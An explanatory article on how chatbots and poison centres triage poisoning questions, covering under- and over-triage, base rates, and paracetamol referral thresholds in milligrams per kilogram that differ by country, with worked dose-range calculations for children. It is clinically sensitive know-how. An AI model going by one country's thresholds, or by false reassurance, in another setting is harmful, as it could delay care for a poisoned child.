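# Under-triage and over-triage when chatbots answer urgent poisoning and exposure questions

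## What makes a poisoning question hard to triage

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. For a possible poisoning, it usually starts at home with a question, before any clinician is involved. For example, a parent finds a two-year-old on the bathroom floor with an open bottle of the painkiller paracetamol (known in the US as acetaminophen or Tylenol). The child seems well, but the parent doesn't know how many tablets the bottle held that morning and asks what to do.

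A person or chatbot answering a poisoning question can give one of four instructions: stay at home, call a poison centre, go to an emergency department, or call an ambulance. Clinicians call the chosen instruction the *disposition*. A *poison centre* is a telephone service whose toxicology-trained staff assess possible poisonings and advise the public and clinicians.

Staying at home, calling a poison centre, driving to the emergency department and calling an ambulance can each be wrong for this child. Staying at home is dangerous if the child has swallowed enough to damage the liver, but an ambulance is unnecessary if the child licked one tablet and spat it out. Driving to the emergency department is unnecessary if the bottle was nearly empty to begin with, and too slow if the child is already hard to wake. Calling a poison centre is usually the safe default, but parents of a child who is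 unresponsive or struggling to breathe should call the emergency number instead, according to Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids*.

*Under-triage* is advice less urgent than the case requires, and it delays treatment. *Over-triage* is advice more urgent than the case requires. It worries families, costs them money, and fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home. *False reassurance* is a separate fault. It means telling someone that an exposure is safe when it is not, or when too little is known to say so. A chatbot that says a toddler is safe without knowing how many tablets are missing has given false reassurance, even if the child turns out to be fine. An answer can also give false reassurance even if it correctly ends with the poison centre's number.

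An *exposure* is contact with a possibly harmful substance by any route, whether or not it causes illness. Swallowing a substance, breathing its vapour and splashing it in an eye all count. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2015) separates exposure calls from information calls, in which nobody has been near the substance and the caller only wants information. The toddler's case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the bottle may have been open for a minute and the toddler may have swallowed nothing.

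Over-triage happened long before chatbots. The Rutgers researchers identified 1,436 cases from 2022 in which a child under six went to a New Jersey emergency department after an unintentional exposure and the family had not called the poison centre first. Two toxicologists independently reviewed a random 348 of them, using only what a parent could have said over the phone. They judged that 38% of the children definitely did not need emergency evaluation and that another 27% probably did not. A 1983 study classed 63% of similar visits as unnecessary. Because every child in the Rutgers sample had gone to hospital, the study could not detect under-triage, in which parents stay at home with a child who needs emergency evaluation.

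### Counting the two errors

Measuring both under-triage and over-triage requires cases that need hospital care and cases that don't. In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers questions about 200 children, half of whom need hospital care.

| | Advice: go to hospital | Advice: stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 children who need hospital care | 95 | 5 (under-triage) |
| 100 children who do not | 10 (over-triage) | 90 |

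*Sensitivity* is the share of children needing hospital care whom the assistant sends to hospital, here 95 out of 100. *Specificity* is the share of children not needing hospital care whom it leaves at home, here 90 out of 100. It is easy to raise either figure to 100% by ignoring the other. An assistant that sends every child to hospital has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so a developer who reports only one figure tells readers very little about how well the assistant triages.

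The table also reduces four dispositions to two columns, so "call a poison centre" must be counted as either urgent advice or staying at home, and the choice changes both figures. An assistant that gives everybody the poison centre's number has perfect sensitivity if that counts as urgent advice, but misses every serious case if it counts as staying at home.

### Why feeling well proves little

Someone who asks about a poisoning often has no symptoms, because people tend to ask soon after the exposure and many poisons act late. Someone who asks about chest pain, by contrast, already has the symptom that makes the question urgent. In the standard example, a person who has taken a dangerous amount of paracetamol may feel normal, or only a little sick, for most of the first day, and the liver injury becomes apparent on the second or third.

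After some exposures, the "wait and see whether symptoms develop" advice that is reasonable for many minor complaints uses up the hours in which treatment would have worked. Acetylcysteine, the antidote to paracetamol, prevents nearly all serious liver damage if it starts within about eight hours of the overdose, but protects less well after that. Activated charcoal, which binds many drugs in the gut before the body absorbs them, is mostly useful in the first hour or so. A button battery stuck in a child's gullet can cause severe burns within two hours.

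Symptoms still matter when present. In the Rutgers review, the toxicologists' concern rose significantly only when a child was already vomiting or feverish. The absence of symptoms is much weaker evidence, and it is least reliable in the first hour.

The answer depends on a few facts about the event, which Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, lists in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* as age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. Weight matters more than people expect. Two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets are an ordinary dose for a 72-kilogram adult, at about 14 milligrams per kilogram. For a 12-kilogram toddler, the same two tablets come to about 83 milligrams per kilogram, six times as much. Drummond, in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, writes that the iron supplement she takes safely on her doctor's advice would be "a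 whole different story" for her three-year-old.

The exact product matters because tablets with nearly identical labels can differ in strength, other ingredients, or how slowly they release the drug. The time since exposure affects whether the absence of symptoms is reassuring and how long is left to treat. A parent may know only the child's age and a brand name, so poison-centre staff ask questions to get the other details.

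### Why most alarms are false

Most exposures do little or no harm. In the latest annual US figures, summarised in National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, the substance was nontoxic or minimally toxic, or the person had at most a minor effect, in 83% of nearly 2.1 million human exposures. Among children under six the share was 97%, and only 1.5% had a moderate effect or worse. Poison centres grade these outcomes coarsely. The *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System Poison Control* defines a minor outcome as minimally bothersome symptoms, a moderate one as more pronounced symptoms that usually require treatment, and a major one as signs that threaten life.

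Nearly all exposures in small children are accidents (99.2% in 2024), and a curious child usually takes a taste or a mouthful. Much of what a toddler can reach is fairly harmless in that quantity. Cosmetics and personal care products, toys and other foreign bodies, and skin creams together made up about a fifth of the substances in these cases. Serious harm is concentrated in a few types of product. Painkillers were 9% of the substances that young children got into in 2024, but they caused 42 of the 189 single-substance deaths that poison centres recorded in children under six from 2020 to 2024. Batteries caused another 18, though they are not among the ten most common exposures.

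The share of cases that are serious is the *base rate*, and a low one does something unwelcome to any alarm. Take the assistant from the table, with its sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90%, and give it 1,000 exposures of which 20 need hospital care. It sends 19 of the 20 to hospital and misses one. It also sends 98 of the other 980. Of its 117 alarms, then, 19 are right, about one in six, whereas in the evenly split table 95 out of 105 were right. The assistant has not changed. In general, the share of alarms that are right equals

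(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With a rare harm, the second term in the brackets swamps the first unless specificity is very high.

Who is asking therefore matters as much as how good the assistant is. In the National Capital Poison Center's figures, 0.3% of unintentional exposures ended in a major effect or death, compared with 7.6% of intentional ones, which include suicide attempts and drug misuse. If the same assistant had to pick out these severe cases, about 3% of its alarms would be right in the unintentional group and about 44% in the intentional group. The risk also varies with age. Among exposed teenagers, 21% had a moderate effect or worse, fourteen times the share among small children.

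A low base rate also makes reassuring answers look better than they are. An assistant that told all 1,000 people to stay at home would be right 98% of the time but would miss every child who needed help, so overall accuracy is close to useless here. Most people who got the bad advice would never find out, because their children would have been fine whatever anyone said.

These base rates reflect how cases ended after advice and treatment, so a child saved from liver failure by an antidote may be recorded as a minor outcome. The share who *needed* hospital care is therefore higher than the share who became ill. As a rough guide to that need, 66.6% of exposures nationally were managed where they happened, without medical intervention. Minnesota Poison Control System's *Annual Report 2024* gives a figure of 92% for home exposures safely managed at home. Much of the gap between the two figures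 probably arises because hospitals call poison centres about patients already in their care. America's Poison Centers (2026), the association of the US centres, reports that 24% of the 2024 cases came from healthcare facilities.

The records have a larger gap, because at least half of the people who died of poisoning in 2024 probably never came to a poison centre's notice. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, reports 75,791 poisoning deaths that year and links the rise over the past decade largely to opioids. Poison centres' figures imply only about 38,000 exposures with a major effect or death in the same year. Nobody has published the base rate of serious poisoning among people who ask chatbots about exposures. It could be lower than among poison centre callers if anxious parents ask about every minor exposure, such as a child licking a crayon. It could be much higher if people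 who would never ring a hotline ask about drugs they have just taken.

### How many people ask chatbots

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a triage question. Among people aged 30 to 49, many of whom have small children, 40% use chatbots for at least one of the eight purposes.

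Regular use is a little lower. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of US adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to PhillyVoice.

In a YouGov survey, 8% of Americans named AI tools as their first stop for health information, against 24% for search engines. *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents by Lurie Children's, found that 38% were most hesitant to rely on AI for health or medical information. None of these surveys covered poisoning, so the number of exposures that reach a chatbot before a poison centre is unknown.

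Some users act on the answer. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of information they got from AI, which it projects to 14 million adults. One user quoted in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) said of ChatGPT, "It'll let me know if something's serious or not." In the Pew survey, 95% of health users called the information at least somewhat helpful. For exposures, that is weak evidence of safety, because serious harm is so rare that nearly everyone told not to worry will turn out to be fine.

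### Why the wording changes the answer

These chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the question, the earlier conversation and what it has already written. Further training steers it towards answers that people find useful. Most chatbots pick among likely continuations with some randomness, so the same question can get different advice on different days.

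A chatbot's reply depends on everything in the question, including its tone. Some variation is appropriate. "My 12-kilo son may have eaten six tablets an hour ago" should get a different reply from "my son got into the Tylenol" because it contains facts that bear on the risk. Variation is a problem when only the framing changes, as when a tired parent adds "he's probably fine, right?" Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that researchers there tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, with scenarios that included someone playing down the symptoms. Smollin warns that a chatbot can start with good advice but give an unsafe reply after a user asks the same thing in several ways.

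A short question also leaves out most of what the answer depends on, and a chatbot can either ask for the missing details or answer without them. Drummond writes that some models ask whether the patient is a child or an adult, but not reliably. She gives no counts, and her employer runs a poison centre. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a better exchange. A 32-year-old who had swallowed her husband's antidepressant asked an AI platform what to do. It gave her the number of the poison centre, where a specialist asked about the drug and the stage of her pregnancy before advising her.

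## How poison centres decide who can stay at home

When the parent of the two-year-old rings a poison centre, a specialist in poison information answers. In Australia most of these specialists are pharmacists with extra training in toxicology; in other countries many are nurses or doctors. For *Tele-triaging*, Koh, Wise and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of the 31 specialists at the New South Wales centre, the largest of Australia's four, and mapped how they handle a call. The specialists gather facts, judge the risk and decide what to advise, but they go back for more facts whenever an answer changes their view of the risk. They look up doses in reference databases and work without decision-support software. They take hard cases to a colleague or to a clinical toxicologist, a doctor who specialises in poisoning.

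### The call, question by question

Danger signs such as unconsciousness, a seizure or trouble breathing come first, because they call for an ambulance whatever the product or dose.

If there are no danger signs, the specialist asks what the substance was, down to the exact product. The New South Wales specialists treat opioids, insulin and sedatives as "red flag" substances and refer people to hospital more readily for them. For a combination product such as a cold remedy, the US guideline *Acetaminophen Poisoning* (Dart, Erdman and colleagues, 2006) advises centres to judge the paracetamol as if it were plain paracetamol, then check whether another ingredient is itself a reason for hospital.

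The specialist divides the amount taken by the person's weight and compares the result with the *referral threshold*, the dose per kilogram at which a guideline recommends going to hospital. An unknown amount is also a reason to go. Under the US guideline, a child under six should go to the emergency department if the dose is at least 200 milligrams per kilogram or if nobody can estimate it. A parent who finds tablets the child was thought to have swallowed may therefore save the child a trip.

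Age matters independently of weight. Adults usually find small children during or soon after the event, and small children seem to tolerate more paracetamol per kilogram than older patients do, possibly because their livers are larger for their size. Teenagers and adults are more likely to have taken the drug on purpose and to hide it. Specialists are more cautious with people over 75, the group whose calls Koh and colleagues studied, because side effects affect them more severely.

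The time of the exposure can change both whether someone needs to go to hospital and how soon. Doctors use a blood test to decide whether to give the paracetamol antidote, but they cannot interpret it until four hours after the dose. Dart and colleagues therefore advise that a child who has accidentally swallowed too much should arrive in time for a four-hour test, with the specialist allowing for the journey and the likely wait. If nobody knows when the child swallowed the tablets, the family should leave at once. Someone who first calls more than 36 hours after a single accidental overdose, and feels well, needs no further checks for paracetamol. Advice to go to the emergency department is therefore incomplete unless it says when. The four-hour rule applies only to paracetamol, and waiting that long after someone swallows a battery would be dangerous.

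The route of exposure determines what the caller should do first. An exposed eye needs rinsing immediately, and someone who has breathed fumes needs fresh air. One accident can involve two routes. The *Rapport Annuel 2025* of Centre Antipoisons, the Belgian poison centre, warns that a child who bites a laundry capsule can also squirt concentrated detergent into the eyes, so a caller who reports only the swallowing may be leaving out an eye exposure.

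Symptoms are mostly a reason to send someone to hospital, and feeling well does little to show that they can stay at home. After paracetamol, repeated vomiting, tenderness under the right ribs or confusion means hospital at any dose. More than half of the older adults whom the New South Wales centre referred to hospital had no effects from the poisoning at the time of the call. The specialists told Koh and colleagues that symptoms had not developed yet, and that they based their decisions on the "expected trajectory".

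If someone may have taken paracetamol to harm themselves, or may have been poisoned by someone else, Dart and colleagues advise sending them to the emergency department immediately, whatever the dose. Any other substances taken also matter, because each has its own dangers and one drug can alter the course of another. One patient swallowed 46 grams of paracetamol with the antihistamine diphenhydramine, which can slow absorption. Early blood tests showed a paracetamol level below the line for possible toxicity, and the level crossed that line only at ten and a half hours.

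The specialist uses these answers to choose a disposition, but "it's not like you can just look at a textbook", as one told Koh and colleagues. A person can only stay at home safely if somebody there can notice a change and act on it. Specialists consider the hour, the distance to hospital, and whether the household or care home has a blood pressure monitor. One asked who would watch a nursing-home resident overnight when there might be no registered nurse on duty. They also listen for anxiety, confusion or limited English, go over the sequence of events again to see whether the account is consistent, and check that the caller has understood the advice. They often choose hospital when they are in doubt.

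A follow-up call lets the specialist leave a patient at home for a few hours when the case is uncertain, and then reconsider. A chatbot that answers once and waits for the user to return can't check back in this way. Dart and colleagues found no studies of how often centres should call back or what kind of follow-up works, so it is unknown how much these calls help.

### How a referral guideline is made

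For the US paracetamol guideline, the national association of poison centres and two toxicology societies appointed a panel of experienced toxicologists and two of the specialists who answer the phones. The team searched the medical literature from 1960 to January 2003. One reader scored the evidence in every relevant article from 1 to 6 by study design and tabulated doses against effects.

The lead author then wrote a draft, answered every comment from the panellists, and revised it until nobody strongly objected. This is a *modified Delphi* process, in which experts reach agreement through rounds of structured comment. Outside reviewers from government, paediatrics, emergency services and consumer organisations then commented, and the panel read their comments without names attached. Each recommendation was graded from A, for the best evidence, to D. The review *Quality improvement strategies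 in the management of poisoning* describes a similar process for the US guideline on tricyclic antidepressants, an older class of drugs that are dangerous in overdose.

The panel followed a careful process but had little strong evidence. The recommendations graded A were about activated charcoal and a stomach drug that does not work as an antidote. Five recommendations cover a single accidental overdose, and these decide who stays at home. Four of them received a D, and the fifth, the threshold for children under six, received a B. The panel found no randomised trials of the toxic dose in children, and in most studies "toxicity" meant a blood level that predicted possible liver damage, not the damage itself.

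Ideally, a referral threshold is well below the doses that cause serious harm. For the tricyclic amitriptyline, the referral dose in Toxbase, the UK's poisons database for clinicians, is 3 milligrams per kilogram. *Trends in tricyclic antidepressant prescribing and poisoning in England and Wales 2016–2020* reports a median dose of 1.75 milligrams per kilogram in cases with no effects, 3.45 in minor cases, 11.01 in moderate cases and 37.93 in severe cases. The median severe case therefore involved more than twelve times the referral dose. But a threshold has to be below the lowest doses in the severe cases, not just below the median.

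The margin is less clear for paracetamol in small children. Dart and colleagues cite reports of actual or potential toxicity in children under six at estimated single doses of 146 to 190 milligrams per kilogram, all below the threshold they chose. They kept the higher threshold because most observational studies suggested that children below it could stay at home if the dose was known, and because toxicity after a single dose was very rare at this age. They suspected that many reports of harm at low doses were based on inaccurate histories, since reported doses correlate poorly with later blood levels.

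That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the reassuring evidence. A child who reportedly swallowed 190 milligrams per kilogram and stayed well may have swallowed only 40 and dropped the rest. If parents tend to overestimate, studies based on their estimates will make high doses look safer than they are. In practice, the same tendency gives some protection, because the specialist also works from the overestimate.

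In 2025 a new panel of 21 experts from four US and Canadian societies updated the guideline. In *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure*, Fox, Dalton and colleagues (2025) collected the guidelines most centres in the two countries were using, reviewed the literature again, and kept the same threshold for a single overdose in small children. They still called the need for standard practice "pressing", nineteen years after the first attempt to standardise it, and warned that some patients die of liver failure after missed diagnoses and late treatment.

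### A year of calls

US poison centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center. Nearly 2.1 million were human exposures, 285,736 were requests for information, and most of the rest concerned animals. Two-thirds of the exposed people stayed where they were, and 1.8% had a major effect or died. The 2025 figures are due this month. According to America's Poison Centers' *Annual Reports* page, each report usually appears the following December so that centres have time to track what happened to patients.

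Calls from hospitals also lower the share of cases managed at home within a single centre. According to Minnesota Poison Control System's *Annual Reports* page, 93% of calls from people's homes in 2025 were managed at home, but only about 63% of all the centre's cases stayed outside a healthcare facility. A developer comparing an assistant's advice with that of poison centres should use the 93% figure, because few of the assistant's users will be asking from a hospital.

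The Belgian centre took 64,775 calls and other contacts in 2025. A record 58,845 of them concerned actual or possible exposures. The public made two-thirds of the exposure calls and health professionals made 16%, while 9% were about animals. Children under five made up about a third of the people exposed. Paracetamol prompted 2,956 calls, more than any other product and up 51% in five years.

Centre Antipoisons also reports that some people now ask an AI platform before they call. Some of these callers had good reason to call, others had no risk of poisoning, and some wanted an expert to confirm what they had read. The centre gives no count of these calls, so its report cannot show whether chatbot use leads too many people to call, or too few.

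### How safe is staying at home?

For *Health care cost savings from Australian Poisons Information Centre advice*, Huynh, Cairns and colleagues (2019) surveyed 958 members of the public who had called the New South Wales centre about accidental exposures. The centre told 90.5% of them to stay at home and sent 5.4% to hospital. Of the callers surveyed, 22% said they would have gone to hospital without the centre.

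In a second survey, the researchers reached 124 callers one to three days after the centre had told them to stay at home. Of these, 121 had done so, and three had seen a family doctor because they were still anxious. None had gone to hospital. This is encouraging, but Huynh and colleagues designed the survey to measure whether people followed the advice rather than whether it was safe. Staff often did not invite callers to take part when the lines were busy. The researchers also could not reach 13 of the 137 people who had agreed to a follow-up call, and anyone who had become seriously ill could be among them.

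The numbers are also far too small to rule out rare serious harm. If researchers follow *n* people and see no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 124 people that is 2.4%, or one in 41, which no poison centre would accept. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 completed follow-ups with no serious harm. Dart and colleagues judged that the studies of small children who had swallowed paracetamol were all probably too small to detect such a rare event.

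Death records indirectly suggest, on a larger scale, that poison centres make few fatal mistakes when they advise home care. The US poison-centre database listed 14 deaths of children under six involving paracetamol between 1990 and 2003. Only one followed a single acute exposure, and that child had also swallowed diphenhydramine and iron. In 2003 alone, centres received reports of 38,989 children under six who had taken a paracetamol product. However, the database misses any death that nobody reported to a centre, and a count of deaths leaves out children who survived liver damage.

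### When specialists disagree

Before the first US guideline, a survey of poison-centre managers found referral thresholds for accidental paracetamol ingestion ranging from 120 to 201 milligrams per kilogram. A child who had swallowed 160 milligrams per kilogram would have gone to hospital in one state and stayed at home in another. Centres with lower thresholds sent more people to hospital.

Specialists within a single centre also disagree. An earlier audit by Koh and colleagues found that New South Wales specialists gave different advice to older adults with similar exposures, which led the researchers to interview the specialists. The advice differed partly because the patients' circumstances differed. A man who has taken his blood pressure tablets twice may be safe at home with an attentive daughter and a blood pressure monitor but unsafe alone, so it is correct to give different advice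 in each case.

Other causes of variation are harder to defend. New specialists keep close to the guidelines, while experienced ones described relying on a "hunch". Workload also matters. One specialist recalled working alone as a newcomer, with seven callers waiting, and feeling the urge to finish each call quickly. Huynh and colleagues report that Australian specialists each answered up to 25 calls an hour in busy periods, against an international standard of eight. The New South Wales centre limits the harm this can do by having a second specialist check every call record. The interviews do not show how much of the variation was good judgement, because Koh and colleagues used their one test case to start discussion and did not compare the answers.

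### Poison-centre advice as a reference standard

To score an assistant, a tester needs a *reference label* for each case, meaning the disposition, or range of dispositions, that experts judge correct. Poison-centre advice is the obvious source of these labels because no other service makes this decision so often, but it has several weaknesses.

People who call a poison centre may differ from those who don't. The Oakdale Leader's *Risk concerns when asking AI health questions* describes a persistent belief that calling automatically leads to an emergency visit, which would deter people who fear the bill. Drummond writes that some people turn to AI because it seems anonymous, particularly for questions about illegal drugs. A test set drawn from poison-centre records would therefore contain too few of some of the cases that chatbots are most likely to be asked about.

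US centres also followed up only 47% of human exposures in 2017, according to Huynh and colleagues, so many case records include the specialist's advice but not whether it was right. Even recorded outcomes depend partly on judgement. *An Analysis of Clinical Outcomes of Exploratory Pediatric Metformin Ingestions*, a study of Texas children who accidentally swallowed a common diabetes drug, notes that the outcome categories have objective criteria but that the specialist still decides which one fits, sometimes without all the facts.

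The Texas researchers also say that centres over-triage partly because specialists must assume the worst case. They may record a licked tablet as swallowed, or a lost tablet as eaten. This caution is sensible on the phone, but an assistant that learns from these labels will learn the same caution and may add more of its own. A tester who treats every hospital referral as correct will also mark an assistant wrong for keeping a child at home when the child didn't need to go to hospital.

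The records also leave out much of the reasoning. New South Wales specialists must enter the substance and the time in mandatory fields, but they note the distance to hospital or the lack of a night nurse in free text only if they have time. One specialist told Koh and colleagues about a coworker who had 30 calls to write up after a busy stretch, hours later and from brief notes. In such records, the same drug and dose can appear with two different dispositions and no visible reason. A developer who trains a model on them will teach it that the choice is partly random. Experts who write new test cases can avoid this by stating who is at home, what that person can monitor and how far away the hospital is. They can also accept more than one disposition where competent specialists would still differ.

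## Comparing an uncertain dose with a referral threshold

To compare a swallowed liquid medicine with a referral threshold, a specialist needs to know how much is missing, how strong it is and what the child weighs:

dose per kilogram = volume missing × concentration ÷ body weight

Suppose a 12-kilogram child has drunk paracetamol syrup of the usual US strength for children's liquid, 160 milligrams per 5 millilitres (32 milligrams per millilitre). The parent finds 20 millilitres left in a 120-millilitre bottle and remembers giving between two and eight 5-millilitre doses since buying it. Those doses account for 10 to 40 of the missing 100 millilitres, so the child may have drunk 60 to 90 millilitres.

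If the child swallowed 60 millilitres, the dose is 60 × 32 = 1,920 milligrams, or 160 milligrams per kilogram. If the child swallowed 90 millilitres, it is 2,880 milligrams, or 240 milligrams per kilogram. The US threshold for a small child is 200 milligrams per kilogram, which this child reaches at 200 × 12 ÷ 32 = 75 millilitres, the middle of the parent's range. If the syrup contained 24 milligrams per millilitre, a common strength in the UK and Australia, even 90 millilitres would come to 180 milligrams per kilogram.

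### Thresholds by country

For the US and Canada, Fox and colleagues recommend hospital referral for anyone who has taken at least 200 milligrams per kilogram or 10 grams of paracetamol, whichever is less, within 24 hours. The 10-gram limit matters only for people who weigh more than 50 kilograms. Chiew, Reith and colleagues (2019), in *Updated guidelines for the management of paracetamol poisoning*, give the same figures for a single exposure in Australia and New Zealand.

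The UK figures are lower. *Management of paracetamol overdose using 12 Hour SNAP regime* (Griffiths, Lazner and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for a children's hospital in Sussex, defines a significant dose as more than 150 milligrams per kilogram in a child under six and more than 75 in a child over six. The Ministry of Defence's *Paracetamol Overdose*, last reviewed in March 2026, uses the same figures but includes six-year-olds in the older group. Both guidelines draw on Toxbase. The Sussex guideline is for children already in hospital, and the military one is for medics without a laboratory who must decide when to start the antidote, so neither is meant for advising parents at home. For adults still at home, the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice gives a UK rule of referring anyone who has taken 75 milligrams per kilogram or more within an hour.

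| | Single exposure, under six | Single exposure, six and over | Repeated doses for pain or fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada (Fox and colleagues) | 200 mg/kg | 200 mg/kg or 10 g, whichever is less | 200 mg/kg in 24 hours; 150 mg/kg a day within 48 hours; 100 mg/kg a day for longer |
| UK (Griffiths and colleagues; Ministry of Defence) | 150 mg/kg | 75 mg/kg | 75 mg/kg in 24 hours, if also above the licensed dose |
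| Australia and New Zealand (Chiew and colleagues) | 200 mg/kg | 200 mg/kg or 10 g, whichever is less | 200 mg/kg in 24 hours; 300 mg/kg over 48 hours; a normal daily dose for more than 48 hours if the person has stomach pain, nausea or vomiting |

For a well child of 12 kilograms after a single accidental exposure, these thresholds lead to different advice:

| Amount swallowed | Dose | US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | UK |
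|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mL at 24 mg/mL | 120 mg/kg | Home | Home |
| 60 mL at 32 mg/mL | 160 mg/kg | Home | Hospital |
| 90 mL at 24 mg/mL | 180 mg/kg | Home | Hospital |
| 90 mL at 32 mg/mL | 240 mg/kg | Hospital | Hospital |

The gap is wider for older children. An eight-year-old who weighs 25 kilograms and takes 2,500 milligrams by mistake has had 100 milligrams per kilogram, which is above the UK threshold but only half the other thresholds.

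Dart and colleagues did not expect paracetamol's toxicity to vary much between countries, but they warned against using the US guideline elsewhere without checking that conditions outside hospital are similar. According to BMJ Best Practice, serious toxicity may occur above 150 milligrams per kilogram in 24 hours, and toxicity occurs rarely between 75 and 150. The UK threshold for older patients therefore catches rare cases that would stay at home under the US and Australian thresholds, but it also leads to more hospital visits.

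Referral thresholds differ by country, so an assistant has to establish where the user is before it compares a dose with one. If it applies the US threshold to a British toddler who has swallowed 160 milligrams per kilogram, it under-triages by British standards. Testers need to specify the country too. If they base their reference labels on the US guideline, they will mark correct British advice as over-triage.

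### Working from a range

Children's Health Queensland's emergency guideline *Paracetamol ingestion* tells clinicians to assume the maximum possible dose when they are unsure how much was taken. The Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Paracetamol poisoning* has the same rule and warns that the stated dose and time of ingestion are often unreliable.

An assistant should work out the lowest dose as well as the highest:

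lowest dose = smallest volume × weakest concentration ÷ heaviest weight

highest dose = largest volume × strongest concentration ÷ lightest weight

If the highest possible dose is below the threshold, the child can stay at home as far as the dose is concerned. If the lowest possible dose is at or above it, the child needs to go to hospital, and more questions about the amount only waste time. If the threshold falls between the two, the assistant should ask a question whose answer could put the whole range on one side of the threshold. If nobody can answer it, the child should be referred.

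For the American child with 60 to 90 millilitres missing, referral depends on whether he drank 75. Asking "how much do you think he drank?" will only get the same guess again. It is better to ask how many doses the parent had already given, because six or more would leave at most 70 millilitres for the child to have drunk, or 187 milligrams per kilogram. The parent may be able to work that out from when they bought the bottle and how many days the child had a fever. If 12 kilograms was a guess, weighing the child could also rule out referral, because even 90 millilitres is below the threshold for a child over 14.4 kilograms.

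Any paracetamol the parent gave on purpose also counts toward the dose. Fox and colleagues treat everything taken within 24 hours as one acute exposure, whatever the pattern, whereas the 2006 guideline used a window of eight hours. If the child drank 70 millilitres this afternoon and had a normal 5-millilitre dose this morning, the total is 75 millilitres, exactly at the threshold, so he should go to hospital. An assistant that asks only about the accident will miss the morning dose.

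In the UK, the same child needs no further questions about the amount, because the whole range of 160 to 240 milligrams per kilogram is above the threshold of 150. With the weaker syrup, the range is 120 to 180, which includes the UK threshold. The child again reaches that threshold at 75 millilitres.

A family whose child is well usually has time to call the poison centre before setting out, since the US guideline calls for the blood test at four hours. A specialist may be able to narrow the dose range in a few minutes. Fox and colleagues use dose to decide on referral only once the specialist has judged the history accurate, so it matters how the parent arrived at each number. An estimate is more reliable if the parent has poured the remaining syrup into a measuring cup than if they are judging by eye from a dark brown bottle.

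### When the worst case becomes needless alarm

The worst-case rule protects children whose parents underestimate, but an assistant can easily overestimate the dose by assuming the worst about everything at once. Suppose the parent of the same child thinks he weighs 11 to 13 kilograms and isn't sure whether the syrup is the 24 or the 32 milligram strength. The lowest dose is now 60 × 24 ÷ 13, or 111 milligrams per kilogram, and the highest is 90 × 32 ÷ 11, or 262. Each assumption behind the 262 is reasonable, but they are unlikely to all be true. It is better to ask the parent to check the label and weigh the child than to assume the worst about both, because checking would take about a minute and remove two of the three uncertainties.

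The size of the bottle also limits how much the child could have swallowed, even when a caregiver says "I don't know how much he drank." Dart and colleagues advise hospital for an unknown amount, but if the child emptied a full 60-millilitre bottle of the US syrup, he swallowed at most 160 milligrams per kilogram and can stay at home under the US guideline. A chatbot that sends him to hospital without asking the bottle's size has over-triaged him. Knowing the size doesn't always rule out a referral, because a full 100-millilitre bottle of the weaker syrup would bring the same child to exactly 200 milligrams per kilogram, the referral threshold.

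The largest plausible amount is a better guide than the largest imaginable one. It excludes syrup that the parent gave last month and syrup that spilled on the carpet, though the spill is hard to measure. When two siblings have shared a bottle, either could have drunk everything, so the assistant should assign the whole missing amount to each in turn. If 80 millilitres of the US syrup is missing, the dose is 213 milligrams per kilogram for a child of 12 kilograms and 160 for a child of 16. In the US only the lighter child needs to go to hospital, while in the UK both do if they are under six.

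Sometimes only the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold. If the child drank 40 to 76 millilitres, and every amount in between is equally likely, there is about a 3% chance that he drank more than 75. With a range of 60 to 90, the chance is 50%. Under a strict worst-case rule, both children go to hospital. The danger also doesn't jump at 200 milligrams per kilogram, and a child at 203 is in hardly more danger than one at 197. Whether a 3% chance of crossing the threshold justifies a night in the emergency department depends on how one weighs the harm of a missed poisoning against the harm of a needless trip.

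Some published advice is more cautious than any dose rule. In another entry, BMJ Best Practice recommends hospital blood tests for children after any suspicion of accidentally swallowing a cough, cold, fever or pain medicine, because the child may look well at first. Read literally, this includes a toddler who only licked the medicine spoon. The advice is hard to reconcile with how poison centres work, since they manage most such children at home. A chatbot that searches the web could find either this blanket rule or a dose threshold, so the developer has to decide which one it should follow rather than leave that to the search results.

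### When a single-dose threshold does not apply

According to Children's Health Queensland, the liver turns about 90% of a dose of paracetamol into harmless products. The rest becomes a toxic substance called NAPQI, which the liver neutralises with its store of glutathione, a protective molecule. When the store runs out, NAPQI starts to kill liver cells. A single-dose threshold is an estimate of how much a well person can take at once before that becomes a danger. It is much less useful if the person has been taking the drug for days, if the drug is still being released in the gut, or if the person's glutathione was already low.

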